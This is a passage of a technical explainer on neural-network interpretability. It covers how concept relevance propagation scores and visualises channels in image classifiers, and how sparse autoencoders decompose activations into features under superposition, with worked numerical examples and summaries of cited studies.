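# Concept relevance propagation and sparse-autoencoder features as units of explanation for neural networks

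## Why is it hard to say what the units of a neural network are?

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are two methods for explaining what happens inside a neural network. CRP starts from a single prediction, such as the label "dog" for a photograph, and works backwards through the network to measure how much each internal part contributed. Researchers train an SAE, which is a separate network, on the internal states of the network they want to understand, to obtain a new and larger set of parts. Both methods need parts that a person can name and score, and it is hard to say what those parts are.

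### Neurons, channels and directions

A neural network consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and a *neuron* is one coordinate of that list. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, apply each small filter at every position in the picture. The neurons in a layer that share a filter form a *channel*. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022), which introduced CRP, identifies one late channel of the much-studied image classifier VGG-16 with fur.

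A layer with only two neurons produces a pair of activations for each input, which can be plotted as a point on a plane, with neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical. This plane is the layer's activation space. A *direction* in it is a fixed mixture of the two neurons. For example, "right" is neuron 1 alone, and "up and to the right" is both in equal measure. A layer with thousands of neurons has an activation space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in it is still a fixed mixture of neurons.

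A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of fur. Research on SAEs generally assumes that each feature has its own direction, and that a layer's activations are the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives reasons to expect this. Networks consist mostly of linear operations, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out such a feature in a single step. The assumption has known exceptions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) cites quantities that vary along curved surfaces in language models and concepts that span several dimensions.

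If the two-neuron layer represents fur and wheels, the simplest arrangement puts fur along neuron 1's axis and wheels along neuron 2's. Both directions can also be rotated by 45 degrees, an example that Shi and colleagues use. Fur then becomes (0.71, 0.71) and wheels become (−0.71, 0.71). The two directions are still at right angles, and a later layer can still recover the exact amount of fur by multiplying each neuron's activation by 0.71 and adding the results, but each neuron now responds to both features.

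To explain a prediction, we have to choose which units to name and determine how much each one mattered. CRP is mainly a way of scoring units, and an SAE is a way of choosing them. The scores depend on which units we choose, as the rotated layer shows. Suppose the network's output is the amount of fur, and we credit each neuron with its activation times its weight in that output. For a photograph with fur and no wheels, both neurons have activation 0.71 and each gets a credit of 0.5. If we add wheels to the photograph, the activations become 0 and 1.41. The output is still 1, because it doesn't depend on wheels, but neuron 1's credit drops to 0 and neuron 2's rises to 1. If we score the fur and wheel directions instead, fur gets 1 and wheels get 0 for both photographs. Both sets of credits are calculated correctly, and they differ only because we chose different units.

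Pixels are units too, but a pixel heatmap does not show which property of a marked region mattered. Achtibat and colleagues give the example of a photograph that a classifier labels "Northern Flicker", a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap marks the black eye and the red stripe on the bird's head, but a viewer cannot tell from it whether colour or shape was decisive. They say the heatmap shows "where" but not "what", and for this reason they move the explanation from pixels to channels.

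### Polysemanticity and superposition

Both neurons in the rotated layer are *polysemantic*, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features. Real networks have many such neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites one in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and describes another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. According to *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues found that neurons in another small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

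Such counts may be unreliable. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) finds that most neurons that fire for both senses of the word "bank" respond to the word itself, whatever it means in the sentence, yet standard metrics count these neurons as mixing two concepts. People are also good at finding patterns. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which the inputs that most strongly activated a random direction looked coherent about as often as those for an actual neuron.

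A layer is in *superposition* when it represents more features than it has neurons, by giving them overlapping directions. A two-neuron layer has room for only two directions at right angles, so if it represents five features, some of their directions must overlap. Reading off one feature then also picks up some of the others, which researchers call interference.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable because there are more features than neurons. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. The rotated layer, for example, has two polysemantic neurons and only two features, which don't overlap. Shi and colleagues also describe networks with more than enough neurons, in which random starting weights happen to push several features onto the same neuron and training leaves them there.

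Bricken and colleagues found another reason that neurons come to represent more than one feature, and it led them to give up on designing language models whose neurons each represent only one. Suppose a single neuron is either on or off, and exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C and D, is present at a time. Each feature calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can be certain of the next word a quarter of the time and must otherwise guess among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, because its loss is lower.

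These causes call for different remedies. If the cause is rotation, an analyst can rotate the axes back and needs no more units than there are neurons. Superposition requires more units than neurons. A new list of units would not help with the on-off neuron, because its activation no longer contains the difference between A and B. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to the polysemantic neurons of a real trained network.

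### Why sparse features can share neurons

Interference reduces accuracy, so it is not obvious why training would produce superposition. Elhage and colleagues explain it by sparsity, meaning that most features are absent from most inputs. For example, few positions in an image contain a dog's head, and few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King. It is even rarer for two such features to be present together.

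To test the idea, they trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they knew in advance. The input x is a list of feature values. Each value is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network squeezes this list into a shorter one, h = Wx, where each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. It then tries to rebuild the input as

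x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a learned offset. The training loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

With five features and a two-dimensional h, the number of features the network represents depends on the sparsity S. When the features are dense, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. At 80% sparsity it represents four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never represents more features than h has dimensions, however sparse the data.

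Shi and colleagues show where the gain from sharing a neuron comes from by working through the smallest case, one neuron and two features. Each feature is present (with value 1) with probability p, independently of the other. The first pushes the neuron's activation up and the second pushes it down, so a positive activation indicates the first feature and a negative one indicates the second. A decoder with a ReLU recovers both correctly unless they occur together and cancel out. That happens with probability p², and both readings are then wrong, so the expected squared error is 2p². Reserving the neuron for one feature and always reporting the other as absent gives an error of p. At p = 0.01, sharing gives an error of 0.0002, fifty times smaller than the 0.01 from reserving the neuron, but at p = 0.5 the two errors are equal.

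The pentagon needs a negative offset as well as the ReLU. Its neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if all directions have length 1, a feature with value 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on the two directions farther away. The ReLU removes the negative readings without changing the true one. The offset can remove the small positive readings, but it also makes the true reading too low. This interference is easier to limit in larger layers. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

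If three features lie at 120 degrees to one another in a plane, a ReLU recovers any one of them perfectly when it occurs alone. But if all three occur at equal strength, they sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish the layer's state from its state for an empty input. In the one-neuron case, a purely linear readout recovers at most half the variance of either feature, no matter how rare the features are, so an analyst who uses only linear tests can miss features that are there.

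These results come from networks with a handful of neurons, and the experimenters defined the features themselves. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much carries over to real networks. Their experiments do show that ordinary training can produce superposition, and that sparsity makes it beneficial.

### When neuron axes are special

If features are directions, there is no reason in some layers to single out the neuron axes. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, keep a list of numbers for each token (a word or a piece of one). Every layer reads from this list, called the *residual stream*, and adds its own result to it, using matrices whose values training can set freely. An engineer could rotate the entire stream, compensate in every matrix that touches it, and get a network that computes the same function in different coordinates.

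In other layers, the choice of axes affects what the network computes. The feed-forward layers of a transformer, usually called MLPs, apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, and so do convolutional layers. If we apply a ReLU to the earlier two-neuron layer, wheels in the unrotated arrangement, (0, 1), are unchanged, but wheels in the rotated arrangement, (−0.71, 0.71), become (0, 0.71). Rotating that result back by 45 degrees gives half fur and half wheels. Researchers say that a layer whose axes matter in this way has a *privileged basis*. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that an MLP's activations just after the nonlinearity have a privileged basis, while its output, one matrix later, does not.

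In practice, the residual stream does not fully fit this argument. A few of its coordinates carry values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found 20 to 60 such outliers among the 1,280 coordinates of a typical layer in a model of 200 million parameters. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed just as well, and the stream's values were no longer heavy-tailed. They thought the most likely cause was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. Later work supports this explanation. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, a LessWrong post, reports that the effect vanishes when plain gradient descent replaces Adam, and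 *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that running Adam's calculations in a rotated basis nearly eliminates the outliers.

So training can make the stream's axes distinctive, but the network does not need them. Comparisons between training runs also support this. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine separately trained copies of the small language model Pythia-70m and finds that their residual streams differ by what looks like a random rotation. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, reports much the same for models about the size of the smallest GPT-2: concepts were represented in nearly perpendicular frames in two runs, but the final answer was read out in the same way. A label for coordinate 300 of one model's residual stream would therefore be useless for a separately trained copy.

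A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes a small model with ten features, five hidden neurons and a ReLU on the hidden layer. When each feature is present at least half the time, every neuron represents exactly one feature. As features become rarer, some neurons become polysemantic, representing more than one feature, and all five are polysemantic once each feature is present less than about 8% of the time. Below 4%, each feature corresponds to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. Whether neurons are good units can therefore depend on the data as well as the architecture.

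### Where the two methods come from

CRP belongs to a line of research on attribution, which divides an output among the things that produced it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), led from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the Technische Universität Berlin, presents a method for scoring how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's decision. The method passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, keeping the total the same at every layer, so it also produces scores for all the neurons in between. Achtibat and colleagues, at the same institutions, used these neuron scores in CRP, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. They used the network's existing channels as the units of explanation, citing earlier evidence that the higher layers of image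 classifiers encode recognisable concepts.

SAEs come from dictionary learning, which describes data as sparse combinations of elements from a large learned collection. Neuroscientists applied it to natural images in the 1990s. Language-model researchers turned to it after first trying single neurons as units. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for GPT-2's neurons, but polysemanticity hindered this work. In the autumn of 2023, two papers proposed learning new units instead. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) noted that there is little reason to expect features to align with the axes of the residual stream. Bricken and colleagues took a layer of 512 neurons and learned dictionaries of up to 131,072 features from 8 billion samples of its activations. They did not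 use the model's output in training, so each feature's effect on that output could serve as a check. By 2024, according to Shu and colleagues, Anthropic had applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI to GPT-4.

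## How does concept relevance propagation explain a prediction?

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 that passes an output score back through a network. CRP repeats this backward pass using only chosen channels, to produce a separate heatmap for each one. It also collects example images so that a person can work out what each channel responds to.

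### Dividing the output

In a linear model, each input's contribution is simply its value times its weight. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* describes LRP as a way to extend this idea to networks with many layers.

Suppose neuron i has activation aᵢ and a connection of weight wᵢⱼ to neuron j in the next layer. Its contribution to j is zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ. Neuron j adds up the contributions from all the neurons below it to get zⱼ, then applies a nonlinearity such as a ReLU.

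LRP goes through these steps in reverse. It starts at the output for one class, such as "dog", before the final step that turns outputs into probabilities. The value of that output is the relevance to divide. If neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, then LRP sends neuron i in the layer below a "message" of

R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ.

A neuron that supplied a third of j's total therefore gets a third of j's relevance. Most neurons feed several neurons in the next layer, so the relevance of neuron i is the sum of its messages:

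Rᵢ = Σⱼ R(i←j).

Relevance passes through the nonlinearity unchanged. A neuron with an activation of zero contributes nothing to the layer above, so it gets no relevance.

The total relevance is the same in every layer, a property known as conservation. We can check this by adding up the relevance of all the neurons in the lower layer:

Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σⱼ (Σᵢ zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ = Σⱼ Rⱼ.

The fraction in the middle equals 1, because the contributions to j add up to zⱼ. This assumes neurons have no bias, a constant that many neurons add to their total. A bias is part of zⱼ but doesn't come from any neuron below, so its share of the relevance isn't passed down.

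A network with three inputs, two hidden channels of one neuron each and one output is enough to show the calculation:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂

h₂ = 2x₂ + x₃

y = 2h₁ + h₂

For the input (1, 2, 1), the channels have activations h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 5, and the output is y = 11. Each channel's relevance is its contribution to this output, which is 2 × 3 = 6 for h₁ and 5 for h₂. Although h₂ is more active, it is less relevant because h₁ has twice its weight in the output.

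One layer further down, h₁ got 1 from x₁ and 2 from x₂, so its relevance of 6 splits into 2 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. Channel h₂ got 4 from x₂ and 1 from x₃, so its relevance of 5 splits into 4 for x₂ and 1 for x₃. The inputs' total relevances are (2, 8, 1), which again add up to 11.

The gradient gives the same numbers more directly. A small increase in x₁ raises y by twice as much, and for x₂ and x₃ the factors are 4 and 1. Multiplying these factors by the inputs gives (2, 8, 1). *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that in ReLU networks the basic LRP rule reduces to roughly this product, and so has an implicit reference point of zero. An input whose value is zero gets no relevance, even if a higher value would have changed the network's prediction.

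### Why researchers use several rules

The basic rule becomes unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of +10 and −9.9 from two other neurons. Its total is 0.1, so the messages are 100 times and −99 times its own relevance. The most common remedy is the ε-rule, which moves the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε. With ε = 0.1, the messages shrink to 50 times and −49.5 times the neuron's relevance, so half of that relevance is lost when they are added together.

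This explains why two papers appear to disagree about conservation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says LRP satisfies it by construction, while *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) says only some LRP rules guarantee it. The ε-rule does not, but it loses little relevance when ε is small compared with the totals.

Another problem with the ε-rule is that it behaves much like the gradient, which becomes very noisy in deep networks. For their image classifiers, Achtibat and colleagues therefore use it only in the fully connected layers near the output. In the convolutional layers they use the z⁺-rule, which leaves out negative contributions. For example, if a neuron subtracts an input of 1 from an input of 3, its output is 2. The basic rule divides a relevance of 2 into 3 and −1, but the z⁺-rule gives 2 and 0.

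The first convolutional layer uses another rule, the "flat" rule, which divides each neuron's relevance equally among all the inputs connected to it, whatever their values and weights. In the small network above, it would change the input relevances from (2, 8, 1) to (3, 5.5, 2.5). This rule makes heatmaps smoother and independent of which pixel value is coded as zero. But it also gives relevance to inputs that have no effect, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* mentions as a general weakness of certain rules.

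So a relevance score depends on the propagation rule as well as the network. Achtibat and colleagues say that LRP can also give different scores for two networks that compute the same function but are written differently, so they first merge certain layers to bring each network into a standard form. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, maps made by mixing rules match the model's behaviour better in experiments than maps from any single rule. Transformers need additional propagation rules.

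### Restricting the backward pass to chosen channels

Before CRP, most researchers treated the relevance of hidden neurons as a by-product because they did not know what the neurons represented. They looked at the pixel heatmap, which adds up the relevance arriving through all channels. In the small network, x₂ gets a relevance of 8, but that total does not show that half came through h₁ and half through h₂.

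CRP separates the two with a mask. The user specifies a set of conditions, θ, which lists the channels that may pass relevance on. For a layer l with conditions θₗ, the message becomes

R(i←j | θ ∪ θₗ) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Σ δ(j, c) · R(j | θ),

where the sum runs over the channels c in θₗ. The term δ(j, c) is 1 if neuron j belongs to channel c and 0 otherwise. All relevance that reaches an unlisted channel is therefore multiplied by zero. Ordinary LRP already does this in the last layer, where it keeps the output for "dog" and drops the outputs for all other classes. CRP allows the same choice in any layer.

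If we keep only h₁, its 6 units of relevance flow down to the inputs as (2, 4, 0). If we keep only h₂, the inputs get (0, 4, 1).

| Relevance passing through | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| h₂ | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Both channels | 2 | 8 | 1 | 11 |

For an image, each row of the table would be a *conditional heatmap*. Conditions on several channels in the same layer combine as a logical OR, so relevance may pass through any of those channels, while conditions in different layers combine as AND. Layers without conditions let all relevance through. For example, the set {"dog" in the output layer, "fur" in a hidden layer} keeps only the relevance that starts at "dog" and passes through the fur channel.

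The mask affects only the backward pass and leaves the network's activations unchanged, so a conditional heatmap divides up the output that the network actually produced. Finding out what the network would do without a channel requires an ablation, which sets the channel to zero and runs the network again. In the small network, ablating h₁ lowers the output from 11 to 5, a drop equal to h₁'s relevance of 6. With a ReLU, the drop and the relevance can differ. In the neuron that subtracts 1 from 3, the first input has a relevance of 3 under the basic rule, but removing it lowers the output by only 2, from 2 to 0.

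Users can also start the backward pass at the channel itself, using its activations instead of a class output. The heatmap then shows where in the image the channel detected something, whereas a pass that starts at a class shows where that detection contributed to the class output.

### Scoring channels

A channel's score for a prediction is the sum of its neurons' relevance. Because relevance is conserved, summing the pixels of the channel's conditional heatmap gives the same total, as the last column of the table shows. We can also sum only the pixels in one region to see which channels mattered there. For a photograph of a white stork, Achtibat and colleagues found that the most relevant channels at the beak responded to red and orange, while those at the wing responded to fine lines and woolly textures.

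These totals can correct a misleading impression from the ordinary heatmap. In one photograph of a dog, the eye stands out most in the heatmap, but the fur channel has a higher total relevance than the eye channel. The fur covers many pixels, so each pixel gets little relevance. For example, if a fur channel had 50 units of relevance spread over 5,000 pixels and an eye channel had 10 units spread over 100 pixels, the eye would look ten times as bright as the fur, even though its channel had a fifth as much relevance in total.

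The heatmap for the woodpecker in the previous section marked the head without showing what mattered there. Using CRP, the researchers identified channels for red spots and black eyes on the head, two channels for dots on the body, and one for stripes. The dotted texture was the most relevant of these. The red-spot channel also responded to a strip of red in the tail feathers.

To test whether the scores reflect what the network uses, Achtibat and colleagues took 250 images that VGG-16 classified confidently, ranked the 512 channels of a late layer by relevance, and set them to zero one at a time. On average, zeroing the 14 most relevant channels lowered the model's confidence by 85%, and zeroing 20 lowered it by 95%. When they started with the least relevant channels, they could zero 508 before confidence fell by 85%.

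The channels removed first were those with negative relevance, which counted against the predicted class. Removing them usually raises the confidence, so the last figure doesn't show that four channels are enough to recognise an object. The experiment does show that the ranking separates important channels from unimportant ones. But it compared the ranking only with its reverse, so we can't tell from it whether relevance ranks channels better than a simpler score, such as activation.

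It takes more channels to account for the relevance than to destroy the prediction. On average, 58 channels carried 85% of the relevance in favour of the predicted class, and 100 carried 95%. About 300 of the 512 channels contributed nothing to a typical prediction. The rest are still far more than most people would want to inspect for one photograph, and the published explanations usually show about five.

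In networks with shortcuts between layers, the choice of layer matters too. In the image classifier ResNet34, one layer received about 52% of the relevance on average, and another received 0.6%. Setting every channel in the layer with 0.6% to zero left the mean confidence above 80%, because most of the computation bypassed that layer.

### Tracing a channel back to simpler ones

The same messages can show which channels in the layer below contribute to a channel. To find how much relevance flows from one channel to a channel in the layer below, we add up the messages between their neurons. In the small network, a third of h₁'s relevance goes to x₁ and two thirds goes to x₂. Repeating this for the most relevant channels, layer by layer, gives a *concept composition graph*.

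In one example, a VGG-16 channel that Achtibat and colleagues call "animal on branch" was relevant when the network recognised a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird. Its relevance came from channels in the layers below for horizontal wood, knobbly brown surfaces, colourful feathers and colourful threads. The graph of these connections applies only to that photograph, because the same channel could rely on fur instead of feathers in a picture of another animal.

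To draw the graph, the researchers run a separate masked backward pass for each channel they want to follow, because relevance from different channels mixes again below the first step, as it does in an ordinary heatmap. For a green lizard, they started from a channel for lizard heads and legs, and the heatmaps for the different paths separated the head from the legs.

### Choosing images that show what a channel does

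A conditional heatmap shows where a channel mattered, and the channel's score shows how much, but someone still has to find out what the channel represents before giving it a label such as "fur". The usual method, *Activation Maximization*, is to find the images on which the channel is most active and look for what they have in common.

Achtibat and colleagues propose *Relevance Maximization*, or RelMax, which picks the images on which the channel is most relevant to the output. For each image x, they calculate

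T(x) = Σᵢ Rᵢ(x | θ),

where i runs over the neurons in the channel, and keep the images with the highest values. A variant uses the largest single Rᵢ instead of the sum.

Activation Maximization and RelMax can select different images because a high activation may have no effect later in the network. The neuron in the earlier example subtracts its second input from its first and then applies a ReLU. If one image produces the inputs 10 and 12, the result is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero, so the first input is highly active but has no relevance. Another image produces 3 and 1, which gives an output of 2. As an example for the first input, Activation Maximization ranks the first image higher, and RelMax ranks the second higher.

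Such differences appear in real networks. The images that most strongly activate channel 350 in one VGG-16 layer show brightly coloured cars and vegetables with a coarse surface. RelMax instead selects alligators, crocodiles and limousines, most of them grey. For the top alligator picture, the channel is the second most relevant in its layer, with 5.1% of the total relevance. For the top picture by activation, an ambulance, it ranks 27th, with 0.8%. The network seems to use the channel mostly for reptile skin, although an artichoke activates it even more strongly. In another network, Activation Maximization suggested that a channel detected thin white lines. RelMax mostly returned images with writing on them, which led the researchers to a watermark in the training data.

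The same thing can happen with simple features. Two channels in the first layer of a bird classifier respond most strongly to green. Their weights show that one suppresses red and the other suppresses blue. The second therefore also responds to yellow (a mixture of red and green light), and RelMax shows that the classifier uses it to detect yellow.

Across the neurons of one channel in a ResNet, average activation and average relevance had a correlation of only 0.11. RelMax was also less sensitive than Activation Maximization to whether images were ranked by the sum or the largest value across a channel's neurons. For one channel, three of the four methods returned scenes from the sea, but picking images by their largest single activation returned the legs of long-haired dogs. Activation Maximization shows what a channel responds to, and RelMax shows how the network uses that response. RelMax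 therefore doesn't necessarily find a channel's true meaning, and Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at the results of both methods.

RelMax has its own bias toward images that the network classifies with high confidence, because relevance starts from the value of the output. When researchers add photographs from outside the training data to get more varied examples, those photographs rank lower because the network is less sure about them. Dividing each score by the total absolute relevance in the layer removes this bias.

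Relevance also depends on the class, so RelMax can show how a channel contributes to each class. One VGG-16 channel was most relevant for strawberries, ambulances and hens. The images for each class show that it responds to red in the berries, the ambulance's stripes, and the hen's comb and wattles.

Even well-chosen images can mislead when they contain several striking things. The researchers therefore crop each image to the area that can affect the channel, calculate a conditional heatmap for it, and black out the parts where the heatmap is below 40% of its maximum. In one example, they say in a footnote, they had been looking at a bright red dot on a bird's head, but the heatmap showed that the channel had responded to the stripes on its breast. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) uses the same cropping and masking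 for networks that locate objects in an image.

According to Fraunhofer HHI's *concept relevance propagation* page, the method has one step done once for each model and another done for each prediction. The first step includes finding example images, which took 21 minutes on one graphics card for 50,000 images and the 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 network. Preparing the masks took another 28 minutes. After that, scoring the channels for a new image and drawing heatmaps for the top few took less than a second.

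### Do people understand networks better with CRP?

Achtibat and colleagues tested their explanations on 125 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants had to judge from an explanation whether a black border around a photograph had influenced the classifier. The researchers had trained one version of VGG-16 on data in which only images from 30 classes had the border, so it learned to use the border as a clue. A second version learned to ignore the border because every training image had one. Cropping out the border lowered the first model's output for the class by 31% on average, and the second's by 0.3%.

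Each participant judged 14 images, seven from each model, using explanations from only one method. Each method had 25 participants. The study compared CRP with LRP and three popular heatmap methods: Grad-CAM, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. With CRP, participants recognised the border's influence in 89.1% of cases where it was real and correctly ruled it out in 72.6% of cases where it was not. Grad-CAM came second, with 74.9% and 52.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing on both.

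| Method | Correct answers | Participants' confidence | Perceived clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with RelMax | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

Participants found CRP the least clear of the five explanation methods, though the difference between it and Grad-CAM was within the margin of error. The researchers think the amount of information may have overwhelmed some participants. Confidence was a poor indicator of accuracy. The group shown Integrated Gradients explanations was the most confident but did hardly better than chance.

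CRP participants were much more accurate than the other groups, but it is hard to say which part of the explanation helped them. They saw the four most relevant channels, each with a heatmap, example images and a short text label. A program called MILAN proposed the labels, and the researchers edited them where they thought it necessary. The other groups saw a heatmap without words. If a label mentioned a border, a participant could have answered correctly without looking at the heatmap. A fairer test of CRP would have left out the labels, or given one group the labels and examples without relevance scores.

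The task was also easier than a real investigation because participants knew which flaw to look for. Achtibat and colleagues mention this and suggest studying how well people do when they don't know what might be wrong.

### One concept per channel

All these explanations assume, in the words of Achtibat and colleagues, that "each filter channel is associated to exactly one latent concept". They make this assumption for simplicity and say that it will not hold in general, since several channels can encode the same concept or encode one together. They expect polysemantic channels, which respond to unrelated things, to be rare, citing earlier work on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. But they describe channel 350, the one for cars and coarse patterns, as polysemantic.

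CRP doesn't need this assumption to calculate relevance. It can score any channel, whatever the channel responds to, and it can score a group of channels by adding up their relevance. The assumption matters when someone names the concept a channel represents. Suppose that in the small network x₁ stands for fur and x₂ for wheels. Channel h₁ responds to both and has a relevance of 6. A person who has seen only furry example images would call it the fur channel and conclude that fur contributed 6 through it, when fur contributed 2 and wheels contributed 4.

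A conditional heatmap can reveal that a channel mixes two things if they are in different parts of the picture, because it will mark both. It helps much less when the two are properties of the same surface, such as a grey colour and a coarse texture. Choosing example images by relevance doesn't solve the problem either, because the top images may all show whichever use of the channel produces higher relevance. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this risk for polysemantic neurons.

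Some explanations are hard to interpret, and it is unclear why. When VGG-16 recognised a koala, four of the five most relevant channels in one layer pointed to its face, but the researchers could not say what any of them represented. Each channel might have mixed several concepts or represented one that people have no word for.

*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) still treats every filter as one concept. It applies CRP to a convolutional network that reads DNA sequences and has a separate output for each cell type. It adds up each filter's relevance over all positions in the sequence and uses conditional maps to find the DNA letters that feed the filter. A filter with two meanings is even harder to notice with DNA, because a person can't recognise a sequence at a glance the way they can recognise a car or an alligator.

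## How does a sparse autoencoder find features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates each of a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, and training adjusts the list until the sums closely match the activations. In the small network of the previous section, fur (x₁) and wheels (x₂) both feed channel h₁, but one unit of fur changes the two channels by (1, 0), while one unit of wheels changes them by (1, 2). An SAE trained on this layer could learn those directions as separate features, along with (0, 1) for x₃, giving it three features for two channels.

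### Encoding and decoding an activation

Researchers first run the network on data, which needs no labels, and save the activations of one layer. Large SAEs need a lot of data. According to Shu and colleagues, Google DeepMind trained SAEs with about 16,000 features on 4 billion tokens, and SAEs with a million features on 16 billion. Researchers also shuffle the activations so that training doesn't pick up patterns that come only from the order of the texts.

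Let x be one saved activation. For each feature i, the SAE has an encoder direction wᵢ, an offset cᵢ and a decoder vector vᵢ. The encoder calculates how active the feature is:

aᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ).

The dot stands for multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results, which measures how far x − b points along wᵢ. If the reading inside the brackets is negative, the feature is off. The decoder then multiplies each decoder vector by its feature's activation and adds them up. The result rarely matches x exactly, so the full decomposition is

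x = Σ aᵢvᵢ + b + ε.

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i, and vᵢ is the direction the feature adds when it is active. The offset b is the same for every input, and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the SAE does not reproduce.

Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the offsets to make the following loss small, on average over all the saved activations:

loss = ‖ε‖² + λ Σ aᵢ.

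The first term of the loss is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the features. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the first term stops the SAE from producing sparse labels from which the original activation can't be reconstructed, and the second stops it from using many small activations on every input. Without the penalty, the SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each neuron one feature for its positive values and another for its negative values, but these features would only represent individual neurons.

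Researchers choose λ, and a higher value gives fewer active features but a larger error. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues varied λ and found a smooth trade-off with no obvious best point. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide up an activation space.

Training can reduce the L1 penalty without making the activations sparser. If we halve every activation and double every decoder vector, the penalty halves but the reconstruction stays the same. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes two remedies, which are to fix the length of every decoder vector at 1 or to multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector.

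Another practical problem is that many features stop activating during training, or become "dead". Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that up to 90% of an SAE's features could die. They reduced the share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4, by starting each encoder direction as a copy of its decoder vector and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reproduce what the active ones miss. Bricken and colleagues instead periodically reset dead features, pointing them at activations that the SAE reconstructed badly.

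### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Suppose also that an SAE has learned these three directions as its decoder vectors, that its encoder uses the same directions, and that all its offsets are zero.

| Features present | x | Readings before the ReLU | Activations | Reconstruction |
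|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) |

A ReLU recovers a feature that occurs alone. When features 1 and 2 are active together, the SAE identifies the right two but gives each a value of 0.5 instead of 1, because each direction has a component of −0.5 along the other. The reconstruction is therefore half as long as it should be.

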